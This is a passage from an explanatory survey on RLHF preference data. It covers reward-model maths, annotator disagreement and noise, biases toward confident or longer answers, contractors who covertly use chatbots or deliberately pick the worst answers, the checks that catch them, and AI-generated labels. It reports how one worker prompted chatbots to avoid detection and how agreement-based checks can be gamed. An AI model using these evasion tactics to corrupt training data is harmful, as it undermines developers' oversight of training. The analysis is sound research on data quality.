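This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Step 4 uses no new human labels, so any bias in the rankings reaches the assistant through the reward model. Training also penalises answers that the model from step 1 would be very unlikely to write, because the reward model's scores are less reliable for unfamiliar kinds of answers.

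A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The errors in these pairs are not independent, since a contractor who misjudges one of nine answers can get eight pairs wrong. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Training on all the pairs from a prompt at once prevented the overfitting.

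### Turning choices into scores

To learn scores from choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change these percentages.

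Training the reward model lowers the average of −log P(the annotator's choice). This loss is 0.31 when the model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the other answer, and 1.31 when it scores it 1 point below. Training therefore raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's.

The formula requires preferences to be consistent. If people prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, it predicts that they prefer A to C by 9 to 1, but real annotators' preferences may not follow this pattern.

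Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether reward models' predicted probabilities matched how often crowd workers chose each answer, using comparisons collected at the AI company Anthropic. The match was very close for models trained only on helpfulness labels. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harm labels were slightly underconfident. The scores can therefore represent crowd workers' choices accurately, but these results do not show that the workers chose the better answers.

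### OpenAI's contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. They also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its researchers on the flags and rankings and a score of 6 out of 7 for the replies, but made the final choice subjectively. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

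The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. If every pair has one better answer and contractors make independent errors at the same rate, each contractor was right about 84% of the time. A second group, hired from the same companies without a screening test, agreed more often, on 77.3% of comparisons. Screening therefore didn't produce higher agreement, though it may have selected people who were better at recognising harmful text.

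Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had merely learned its own annotators' tastes by dividing the contractors into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The model correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors in the held-out group, compared with 72.4% for those it was trained on. The drop is small, but all five groups had passed the same screening and read the same instructions, so the test provides little evidence of how well the model would predict a different population's choices.

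Most comparisons had a label from only one contractor because of cost. Judging by the earlier budget experiments, this was probably sensible for training, since a model can generate more answers cheaply and the contractor's time is the main expense. However, one label cannot show whether other people would have disagreed, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest repeated labelling to find such cases.

The labels also depended on instructions that changed during the project. Contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but did the reverse for the final evaluation. A contractor who followed the instructions correctly both times could therefore prefer different answers.

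The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The unscreened group had similar preferences.

### Closer and looser supervision

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes giving Scale AI written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. Scale AI's annotators often disagreed with the researchers about which summary was best. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the annotators also tended to prefer summaries that copied text from the original, and the trained model learned to copy heavily.

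To collect comparisons of Reddit post summaries, Stiennon and colleagues trained every annotator, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. The 64,832 comparisons took annotators thousands of hours. The annotators agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73% of the time).

Anthropic supervised its annotators much less. Bai and colleagues let crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them for the quality of their writing rather than the accuracy of their labels. About 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the early data. The table compares agreement in the four projects. Its kappas are approximate because they were calculated from the published percentages and ignore ties.

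| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2019 | Annotators and researchers | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Summaries, 2020 | Annotators and researchers | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Contractors with each other | 73% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowd workers and researchers | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |

The 2020 summaries were much better than the earlier ones, but this is weak evidence that closer supervision helps, because Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models and changed the training method. When labellers agree closely with researchers, the reward model learns the researchers' idea of a good summary.

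Anthropic's reward model did surprisingly well given how poorly the crowd workers agreed with the researchers. On a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harm, it chose the intended answer 86% of the time, while another research team reported an average of 75% for people. On a sample of about 320 ordinary comparisons, it agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the workers did. Many of the workers' disagreements with the researchers were probably random enough for training to average them out.

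### What random flips do to the scores

Random flips affect a reward model much as they affect any other classifier, but they also shrink the score gaps. Suppose 90% of careful judges prefer response A to response B. Flipping 20% of the labels at random reduces the share that favour A to 74%, as in the first example of random flips. The true score gap is log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, but the gap inferred from the flipped labels is log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05.

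| True preference for A | Preference seen in labels | True score gap | Inferred score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

A still scores higher in every row, but large gaps shrink more than small ones, and even a unanimous preference would produce an inferred gap of only 1.39. A disastrous answer may therefore score only slightly lower than a mediocre one. This matters when the assistant's training balances the reward against something else, such as the penalty for departing from the original model.

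### How confidence and length can reverse the order

Errors that favour a particular style can make the worse answer score higher. Suppose answer A is correct but cautious, and answer B is wrong but confident. Suppose also that 40% of annotators check the facts, and 90% of those prefer A. If the other 60% guess at random, A wins 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66% of the comparisons. If they all choose the more confident answer, A wins only 36%, and the reward model learns to score B higher. More labels from the same people would make this wrong ranking more certain.

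In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers from Prolific rate the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by language models, while other workers checked the texts for specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the quality scores most, and factual errors lowered them much less. The workers were paying attention, since they gave lower ratings to answers that belonged to a different prompt more than 97% of the time.

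The researchers then told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, hid those instructions from the workers, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. The workers missed factual errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer.

Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, because better answers could also sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence, since the models differed in more than their use of RLHF.

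Anthropic's data had similar problems. Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful", but the workers still often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. In its three most confident mistakes on a separate test, the reward model scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst one, the higher-scored answer explained American presidential elections but gave the wrong number of electors. People had written the test answers, while the reward model had been trained only on answers written by models, which may partly explain the mistakes.

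A reward model can also exaggerate its annotators' preference for length. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries, and asked others to compare the versions. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Length also accounted for about a third of the advantage of their largest RLHF model over a model trained only on example summaries.

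Instructions can create a bias in the other direction. OpenAI told its contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts, and InstructGPT sometimes hedged when it should have answered. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the reward model had learned to favour hedging in general.

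### Why annotators choose different answers

Many disagreements between annotators are not mistakes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Each has at least 10,000 pairs, and several people judged each pair. Annotators preferred different answers on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers left out cases where everyone had only a slight preference or none. Weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

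The researchers read samples of these pairs and listed the likely causes of disagreement. A pair could have several.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Personal taste | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

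People prefer longer answers on average, but they often disagree about how much detail a particular answer needs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from personal preferences rather than annotator errors. However, they inferred the causes from the answers and agreed only moderately with one another when classifying the same pairs, so their percentages for each cause are rough.

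The Bradley-Terry model represents disagreement among annotators poorly. If half of them strongly prefer a short answer and half strongly prefer a long one, the two answers should get equal scores, just as they would if no annotator had a preference. But the reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested often scored one answer clearly higher even when annotators were divided, including when the researchers trained the models on every annotator's label instead of the majority's.

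Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict both the average score for each answer and how much people's scores would vary. On MultiPref, it predicted individual preferences as accurately as the standard model (66% for both). It was better at identifying pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, but its area under the ROC curve was still a modest 0.62, compared with 0.46 for the standard model. The researchers did not use the new model to train an assistant. A developer could use it to find divisive requests and then decide on a policy for them, such as asking the user to clarify.

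### Removing or flipping suspect labels

Researchers often treat labels to which a model assigns a low probability as errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the noise in several preference datasets using Cleanlab's software, which grew out of the method that found wrong labels in ImageNet. The software flags 39% of Anthropic's comparisons and 48% of those in the SHP dataset, but only 3.6% in HelpSteer and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, which combines labels from people and AI models.

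The high figures can't be taken as rates of random error. If 48% of labels were randomly flipped, a reward model would need about 500 times as many comparisons as with clean labels. The software finds labels that disagree with a classifier's predictions, and that disagreement can also arise when the answers are almost equally good, people's tastes differ, or the classifier is weak. A low figure doesn't prove that the labels are good either, since a classifier can easily predict a consistent bias.

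Automatically flipping the flagged labels can make the labels less accurate. In the earlier example, 64% of annotators chose the confident wrong answer. A model that has learned their preference would flag the labels from the other 36%, who were right, and flipping those would leave every label favouring the wrong answer.

The second problem is that relabelling can erase real disagreement, even when annotators have no bias. If 75% of people really prefer A, the other 25% of labels are not errors, and the Bradley-Terry model cannot infer the correct score gap of 1.10 without them. Flipping or removing them makes the preference look unanimous and the gap far too large. Dropping the whole pair avoids this, but the training data then loses a request on which people disagree. HelpSteer2 left such high-disagreement pairs out of its original release.

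*Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a comparison of cleaning methods, defines clean data as pairs of answers with a reliable label marking the better one. This definition suits factual questions but does not account for the divided preferences that Zhang and colleagues found.

A developer could instead keep the labels and allow for flips in the formula. If e is the flip rate and P is the Bradley-Terry probability, the predicted share of labels that favour A becomes

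(1 − e)P + e(1 − P).

With a flip rate of e = 0.2, a reward model trained on labels that favour A 74% of the time would correctly estimate the true preference for A at 90%. But a true preference of 74% with no flips would produce the same split, so the labels for that pair cannot distinguish the two cases. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip rate depend on the request and the two answers. This is more realistic than using one rate for every pair, but it makes the cases even harder to distinguish unless the developer has other evidence about which pairs annotators misjudge.

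Tests of newer methods often avoid this difficulty by adding errors deliberately. *PLC-DPO* (2026) corrects labels for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its noise test swaps the preferred and rejected answers in 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of training pairs, chosen at random. The errors already in the data remain, so if 16% of the labels were wrong to begin with, swapping 20% at random would bring the total to about 30%.

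*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) also adds noise by swapping pairs at random. Passing such a test shows that a method can cope with random flips, which leave the overall order of answers intact. A more demanding test would swap mainly the pairs in which the worse answer is longer or more confident, then check whether the trained assistant makes more factual errors.

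In the same paper, the researchers build small sets of 256 and 512 pairs for comparison with an older method that needs some clean labels. Three language models check each pair, and the researchers flip the label only if all three mark it as wrong. Requiring unanimity prevents many needless changes, but not those caused by a bias the three models share.

Some researchers improve the answers instead of the labels. *PLC-DPO* also trains on HH-Golden, a version of Anthropic's data in which better answers replace the ones that crowd workers preferred. This makes the preference labels more likely to be correct, even though nobody has relabelled the pairs.

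### Asking about one quality at a time

Developers can also prevent some disagreements by changing the question. If one answer is more helpful and the other is safer, annotators asked to choose the better one must decide how much each quality matters, and they will decide differently. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compares one overall question with separate questions about helpfulness and safety. Crowd workers agreed with each other 61.7% of the time on the overall question, 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. They also agreed with the researchers more often when the questions were separate. Separate labels also let the developer set the balance between helpfulness and safety during training.

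Asking about factual accuracy separately doesn't make annotators better at checking facts. Hosking and colleagues' workers still missed errors in assertive answers when asked this question. They also rated an answer as less factual when it belonged to a different prompt, although the mismatch didn't affect whether its statements were true. The researchers suspect that workers first formed a general impression, which then influenced every other rating. They suggest training annotators and giving them precise instructions with several examples, which would make preference labelling more like the supervised work on summaries and less like cheap crowd labelling.

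## Contract annotators who use chatbots or answer at random

Preference labels are useful only if annotators read both answers before choosing, and annotators have reasons not to. Annotators paid per comparison earn more per hour by skimming. Those paid hourly may still skim to avoid the dullest part of the job, or because they are short of time. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, a repost of a 2025 Guardian report, describes a Google contractor under pressure to finish dozens of rating tasks a day, each within 10 minutes.

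Checking whether a contractor picked the better of two long answers about tax law costs about as much as the first label did, because someone else has to read both answers. A company can therefore check only a sample.

The threat of dismissal is a weak deterrent when the job is insecure anyway. Suppose a chatbot saves a contractor $60 worth of effort a week, and the company has a 5% chance each week of noticing and ending the contract. Honest work is better only if the contractor expects to earn more than $60/0.05 = $1,200 from the job in future. Many can't expect that much. In June 2026, a worker whom New Scientist called Alice complained that companies hire struggling people on very low pay and drop them when projects end without warning, according to HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports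 that Outlier, a platform for AI training work, advertised some British jobs at less than the minimum wage, with lower rates for onboarding that could be zero.

### How many crowd workers use a chatbot

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated how many Mechanical Turk workers were using a language model about six months after ChatGPT's release. They paid workers $1 to summarise a medical paper's abstract in about 100 words, a task they chose because it is laborious for people and easy for chatbots. They collected 46 usable summaries from 44 workers.

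GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT, so they trained their own classifier. They used summaries people wrote for a 2019 study and 320 that ChatGPT wrote for the same task. The classifier was right 99% of the time on summaries not used in training.

The classifier rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely to be machine-written than not, and gave 15 of them (33%) at least a 98% probability of being machine-written. The researchers had also recorded keystrokes, which were consistent with these results. At the 98% threshold, the classifier labelled all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting as human. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract, it labelled ten as machine-written.

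With so few summaries, the margins of error run from 20% to 61%. Nobody knows which workers used ChatGPT, and the 99% accuracy applies only to unedited ChatGPT text. The task was also close to a worst case for chatbot use, because writing a summary takes minutes. Choosing a label can take seconds, so an annotator who only clicks buttons has less to gain from a chatbot.

In a follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the same task to 168 Prolific workers and estimated that about a third used a language model. In a further experiment with 720 workers, asking them directly not to use one and showing the abstract as an image, so that they couldn't copy it, reduced the estimated share using one from 27.6% to 15.9%. Of 31 workers whose timing or pasted text indicated that they had used a language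 model, only 11 admitted it afterwards.

The suspected machine summaries were better by one measure, keeping 40% of the important keywords compared with 31% for the others. They also resembled one another much more than the others did. A requester who checked only the quality of each summary would have had no reason to object to them.

More recent figures for chatbot use vary widely by platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports a survey of 250 people about drones and privacy, run in July and August 2025. Xu and Malkin flagged participants who admitted using AI, who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted at least once per open question. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, although everyone had an approval rate above 98%.

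The Mechanical Turk figure may cover fewer than 49 people, because about 41% of the participants there had closely related internet addresses, which could mean that a few people were running many accounts. The lower figure for Prolific does not show that chatbot use fell there after 2023, because the tasks and detection methods were different.

Researchers often don't notice when crowd workers use chatbots. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 had seen answers they attributed to language models. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had. Six of the 44 had kept such answers in their data without any special treatment.

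### The contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers

All these measurements come from writing tasks on open platforms. Much less is known about the contractors who supply preference labels to AI companies, and most of what is known comes from journalists. The technology news site 404 Media published two reports on OpenAI's contractors in September 2026.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how hundreds of contractors rate answers to real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several possible answers. OpenAI told Cox that it first runs the conversations through a filter that removes personal information, but acknowledged that some can get through.

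Eight days later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. He had obtained internal documents and spoken to three people who worked on OpenAI projects, some of which can include more than ten thousand contractors. One of the three said companies remove people for using AI "all the time". Another admitted doing so and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

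Some contractors review other contractors' work. One document bars these reviewers from using GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools are unreliable, and from using AI themselves, even Grammarly. They look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They must not tell a suspected contractor which signs they noticed, since that would teach people how to hide their AI use.

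Two of the three contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people for AI training. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. Mercor did not say in the statement what counts as confirmation. OpenAI gave no detailed reply in the article, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

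A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose an answer at random or deliberately chose the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating answers too.

The documents are good evidence that the ban exists and that someone considers automatic detectors useless for enforcing it. The interviews can't establish how common the practice is. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, which could mean 1% or 30%. Cox had publicly asked prompt reviewers to contact him, so his sources may not be typical. Some of the people removed may have been innocent, since reviewers judge largely by style. Cox does not say whether any of the fourth contractor's sabotaged labels were for OpenAI, or whether the companies discarded them before training.

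New Scientist's interviews suggest the problem extends beyond one company's projects. Alice said every company she had worked for had explicit rules against AI. In passages reposted by the forum user Infrapink, she said she avoided detection by telling the chatbot to leave out the usual signs, and that she thought only "the sloppiest of users" got caught. Another worker, Bob, broke the rules at Outlier and was then promoted to a job that included catching others who did so. He said managers' attitudes ranged from mild tolerance to an outright ban.

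A third worker, Carol, first used a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income. She now uses one model to write scenarios and another to create the files that go with them. Her account suggests that strict quality checks can push anxious workers towards AI. These accounts again come from a few anonymous people who chose to talk.

### How much harm each shortcut does

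Random answers do fairly little damage. If a tenth of preference labels are random, the signal in the data falls to 90%, and by the earlier rule a developer needs about 1/0.9² = 1.23 times as many comparisons. If a tenth instead come from people who deliberately pick the worse answer, each bad label cancels a good one, so the signal falls to 80% and the developer needs about 1/0.8² = 1.56 times as many.

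The fourth contractor was therefore probably right that one person makes little difference, provided the bad labels are spread over all kinds of questions. Consistent sabotage is also easy to detect where the company has gold labels, because someone who always picks the worse answer will fail almost every test question. Snow and colleagues' weighting would count that person's votes in reverse. Someone who alternates between random and worst choices is harder to detect.

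Chatbot answers may be more accurate than a tired contractor's, but contractors who use the same chatbot will share its mistakes, so collecting more votes does not remove them. The developer also pays human rates for labels it could have generated itself, and no longer knows whose preferences the reward model is learning.

Reports on this subject often mention model collapse, in which models get worse after training on text that other models wrote. That risk applies more to the examples and critiques contractors write than to their choices between answers. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that collapse is a worst case that probably isn't happening, because even 10% human data can prevent it.

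### Test questions, timing and screenshots

Hidden test questions, gold items mixed in with the ordinary work, catch random answers well. Suppose a contractor must get at least eight of ten two-choice questions right. Someone guessing has a 5.5% chance of passing, while someone who is right 95% of the time has a 99% chance.

Test questions are much weaker against chatbots, because a fair test question needs a clear answer, and chatbots handle such questions best. When Xu and Malkin gave their survey's comprehension question to three current chatbots, all three got it right. Yet only 67% of the participants they suspected of using AI answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the others. The researchers think that some of the suspected participants used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly. Test questions still catch those people, but not someone who gives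 the whole task to a chatbot.

A test can also check for AI use directly. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 named a scientist or technologist, six of them Alan Turing, while one of the other 153 participants did. The test works only while workers don't know about it, and it needs a written answer, so it doesn't apply when a contractor just clicks on the better of two answers.

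Timing is a poor sign of AI use. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI answers, 28 treated unusually fast work as a clue. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, although the difference was not statistically significant. Fast work is still a reasonable sign of carelessness, but workers can learn to hide their speed by leaving the page open before they submit.

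Blocking copy and paste had mixed results on Mechanical Turk. At least 27.5% of participants may still have used a language model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. The keystroke record was missing for 13.7%, which suggests they had disabled the survey's tracking code.

Outlier used a program called Hubstaff to take screenshots of workers' desktops at random times. Bob looked through them and found ChatGPT open in other tabs, and even folders with incriminating names. Screenshots would miss a contractor who photographs the task with a phone and reads the chatbot's answer there.

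### When agreement checks reward the wrong workers

Without gold labels, a company can keep the contractors who agree most often with the others. This can reward people who do no work. Suppose 95% of comments are harmless and careful annotators are right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two careful annotators agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of comments. Someone who answers "harmless" every time without reading agrees with a careful annotator whenever the careful one says "harmless", which is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of the time.

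The lazy annotator gets the better score even though they miss every harmful comment. With two categories and equally accurate annotators, this happens whenever the share of the common answer, h, is larger than the annotators' accuracy, p:

lazy agreement − careful agreement = (2p − 1)(h − p).

Contractors who label preferences share habits, even though no single label is the usual answer. If careful contractors choose the longer answer 75% of the time, someone who always chooses it will agree with them on 75% of comparisons. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed with each other on only 72.6%. A bonus for agreement makes this worse, because it pays contractors to guess what others will choose instead of reporting what they think. It also penalises a contractor who notices a mistake that everyone else has missed.

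Peer-prediction payments are meant to fix this by paying for agreement beyond what chance would produce. In a simple version, a worker gains a point for matching a partner's answer on the same item and loses a point if their answers on two different items match. An annotator who always says "harmless" matches equally often in both cases and earns nothing on average. But the method fails when workers use the same chatbot. The table uses the same comments as before, and the chatbot is also right 90% of the time.

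| Worker and partner | Match on the same item | Match on different items | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read carefully | 82% | 76% | 0.06 |
| One always says "harmless", the other reads carefully | 86% | 86% | 0.00 |
| Both copy the same chatbot | 100% | 76% | 0.24 |

The two copiers earn four times as much as the careful pair without coordinating. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) addresses how to judge data like this without gold labels. The company could run popular chatbots on the same items and pay workers only for agreement that the chatbots' answers don't predict. But it would have to guess which chatbots people use, and an honest worker who agrees with a chatbot because it is right would earn less.

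Copying also makes a whole dataset look more reliable than it is. Suppose that two categories are equally common, that every annotator is right 80% of the time, and that errors are independent. Any two annotators then agree on 68% of items on average, which is a kappa of 0.36. If half the annotators switch to the same chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time, a quarter of the pairs are now two chatbot users who agree on every item. Average agreement rises to 76% and kappa to 0.52, although the labels are no more accurate. A developer who estimated the annotators' accuracy from that agreement, assuming independent errors, would get 86%.

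Workers who separately ask the same model probably get much the same answers. When Donhauser and colleagues repeatedly prompted language models to label restaurant reviews, the answers agreed very closely, even with settings meant to produce some variety.

*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) reports signs that language models and crowd workers tend to make the same mistakes when labelling the intent behind dialogue, which inflates the measured agreement between them. Workers who copied from a chatbot would produce this pattern, but so would dialogues that mislead both people and models, even if no worker cheated.

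### The move to specialist contractors

AI companies increasingly hire people with qualifications instead of general crowds. The Guardian's 2025 report describes contractors who correct Google's chatbot on subjects from medicine to astrophysics. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* includes a journalism graduate who became a data labelling analyst for Meta. Mercor calls its contractors experts and says it hires them for their judgement. International Business Times reports that some work on ChatGPT conversations pays more than $50 an hour.

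Hiring a general crowd for simple labelling has become harder to justify, because developers can get labels directly from a language model. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each example. Their agreement was close to random, and their labels were worse than those of experts or language models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested 165 American crowd workers on 20 texts, half easy and half hard for language models to agree on. The crowd workers agreed less with the study's other human annotators than the language models did, even though the researchers had blocked copying and pasting and screened for bots. Twenty texts are a small sample, but both results suggest that an ordinary crowd is poor value for money.

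Credentials do not necessarily solve the problem. The best evidence for them comes from tasks that need specialist knowledge, such as the medical tasks described earlier. When Donhauser and colleagues tested an everyday task, labelling the topic and tone of restaurant reviews, students agreed with each other about as well as crowd workers did. The students' agreement varied unusually widely in some batches, apparently because some students had misread the guidelines. The researchers then added a warning to the crowd workers' version of the guidelines, so the comparison slightly favours the crowd workers.

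A physics degree suggests that an annotator can judge an answer about physics, but the annotator may still not read it. Higher pay gives specialists more to lose if they are caught using a chatbot or answering at random, but it also makes each hour they save this way more valuable. If the label comes from a chatbot, the specialist's knowledge is wasted. Careful supervision may matter as much as the degree, since the labels that improved Umansky and colleagues' model came from trained research assistants.

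To measure the value of credentials, a company could give the same pairs of answers to specialists and to general contractors, with the same pay, time and monitoring. The questions would need answers that can be verified independently, such as programs that can be tested. If specialists did better only on questions in their own field, the company could send them only those questions and save money by giving the rest to general contractors. If they did better on everything, the advantage would probably come from care or motivation, which the company might get from general contractors by paying them more and keeping them longer.

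## Preference labels generated by AI

A developer can ask a language model to compare the answers instead of paying contractors, who may secretly use a chatbot themselves. This AI feedback avoids the problem of careless annotators, but a single model can repeat the same mistake across millions of labels.

### From a model's choice to a training label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical procedure. The rater, a language model, receives instructions, some text such as a user's request, and two responses numbered 1 and 2. The prompt ends with "Preferred Response=". The developer looks up the probabilities that the model gives to "1" and "2" as the next word. If these are 0.60 and 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, dividing each by their sum gives a soft label of 75% for the first response and 25% for the second.

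The reward model learns from this label by minimising

−q log P − (1 − q) log(1 − P),

where q is the soft label for the first response and P is the Bradley-Terry probability. The loss is lowest when P equals q, which for a 75% label means a score gap of 1.10. If the developer recorded only the AI rater's choice, the label would be 100% and training would keep widening the gap. Human annotators would often split their votes on such a pair, but a model that must pick one response usually picks the same one every time.

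Developers can also ask the model to reason in writing before it chooses. In Lee and colleagues' tests on summaries, this raised agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 77.5%. Adding worked examples did not help, and adding eight lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

### Early experiments, 2022 and 2023

Anthropic was the first to train an assistant on preference labels generated by AI. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used AI labels for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness. For each comparison, the AI rater received one of 16 written principles at random, such as one to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons and 135,296 human ones. A developer can change the rules by rewriting the principles and relabelling everything, without hiring annotators.

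Soft labels, which record the AI rater's probability for each response, worked much better than labels that recorded only its choice. When the rater reasoned first, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, because the reasoning already contained a choice. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% gave better results. Under this limit, a 99% label becomes 60%, and the score gap it implies falls from 4.60 to 0.41.

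Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels. However, these workers were told to prefer refusals that included an explanation over evasive ones, while the workers who supplied the human training labels had often rewarded evasion. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the change in instructions.

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, compared ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers on ordinary labelling. Both classified 6,183 tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance and framing, using the same instructions. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and cost less than $0.003 per label, about a thirtieth of the workers' price. Trained students provided the gold labels, and the researchers measured accuracy only on texts where the students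 agreed, which leaves out many of the hardest cases.

ChatGPT was also consistent. Two runs gave the same label 91% of the time at its default setting and 97% at a less random one, compared with 56% for pairs of crowd workers. But its accuracy at separating relevant from irrelevant texts ranged from 59% to 83% across the four samples. If errors were independent, two runs that were each 83% accurate would agree about 72% of the time, so ChatGPT was repeating many of its mistakes. In the worst sample, it kept misclassifying tweets about the suspension of particular users, a case for which the instructions gave no example.

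Lee and colleagues at Google tested whether AI preference labels train as good an assistant as human labels do. They trained one set of models on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2, a Google language model. People preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to those of a model without preference training 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the human-feedback model. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. In direct comparisons, neither method had a significant advantage. On a third task, people rated 88% of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, compared with 76% of the human-feedback model's.

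The AI rater agreed with human labels on 78% of summary pairs. Lee and colleagues compare this with 73% to 77% agreement among people, but the AI rater had an easier test because they kept only pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident.

A much smaller rater matched the human labels only 62.7% of the time, but in 68% of comparisons people preferred summaries from the model trained on its labels to the baseline's. That rate was not significantly different from the 71% for the model trained on the large rater's labels. Many of the small rater's extra errors were probably random enough for training to average out.

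### How newer models compare with human raters

Researchers who use AI raters now often check them against people. In three checks from 2026, the AI rater agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

| Task | AI rater and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Rating support for limits on human rights from 1 to 5 | 80% and 62% exact agreement | 56% exact agreement |
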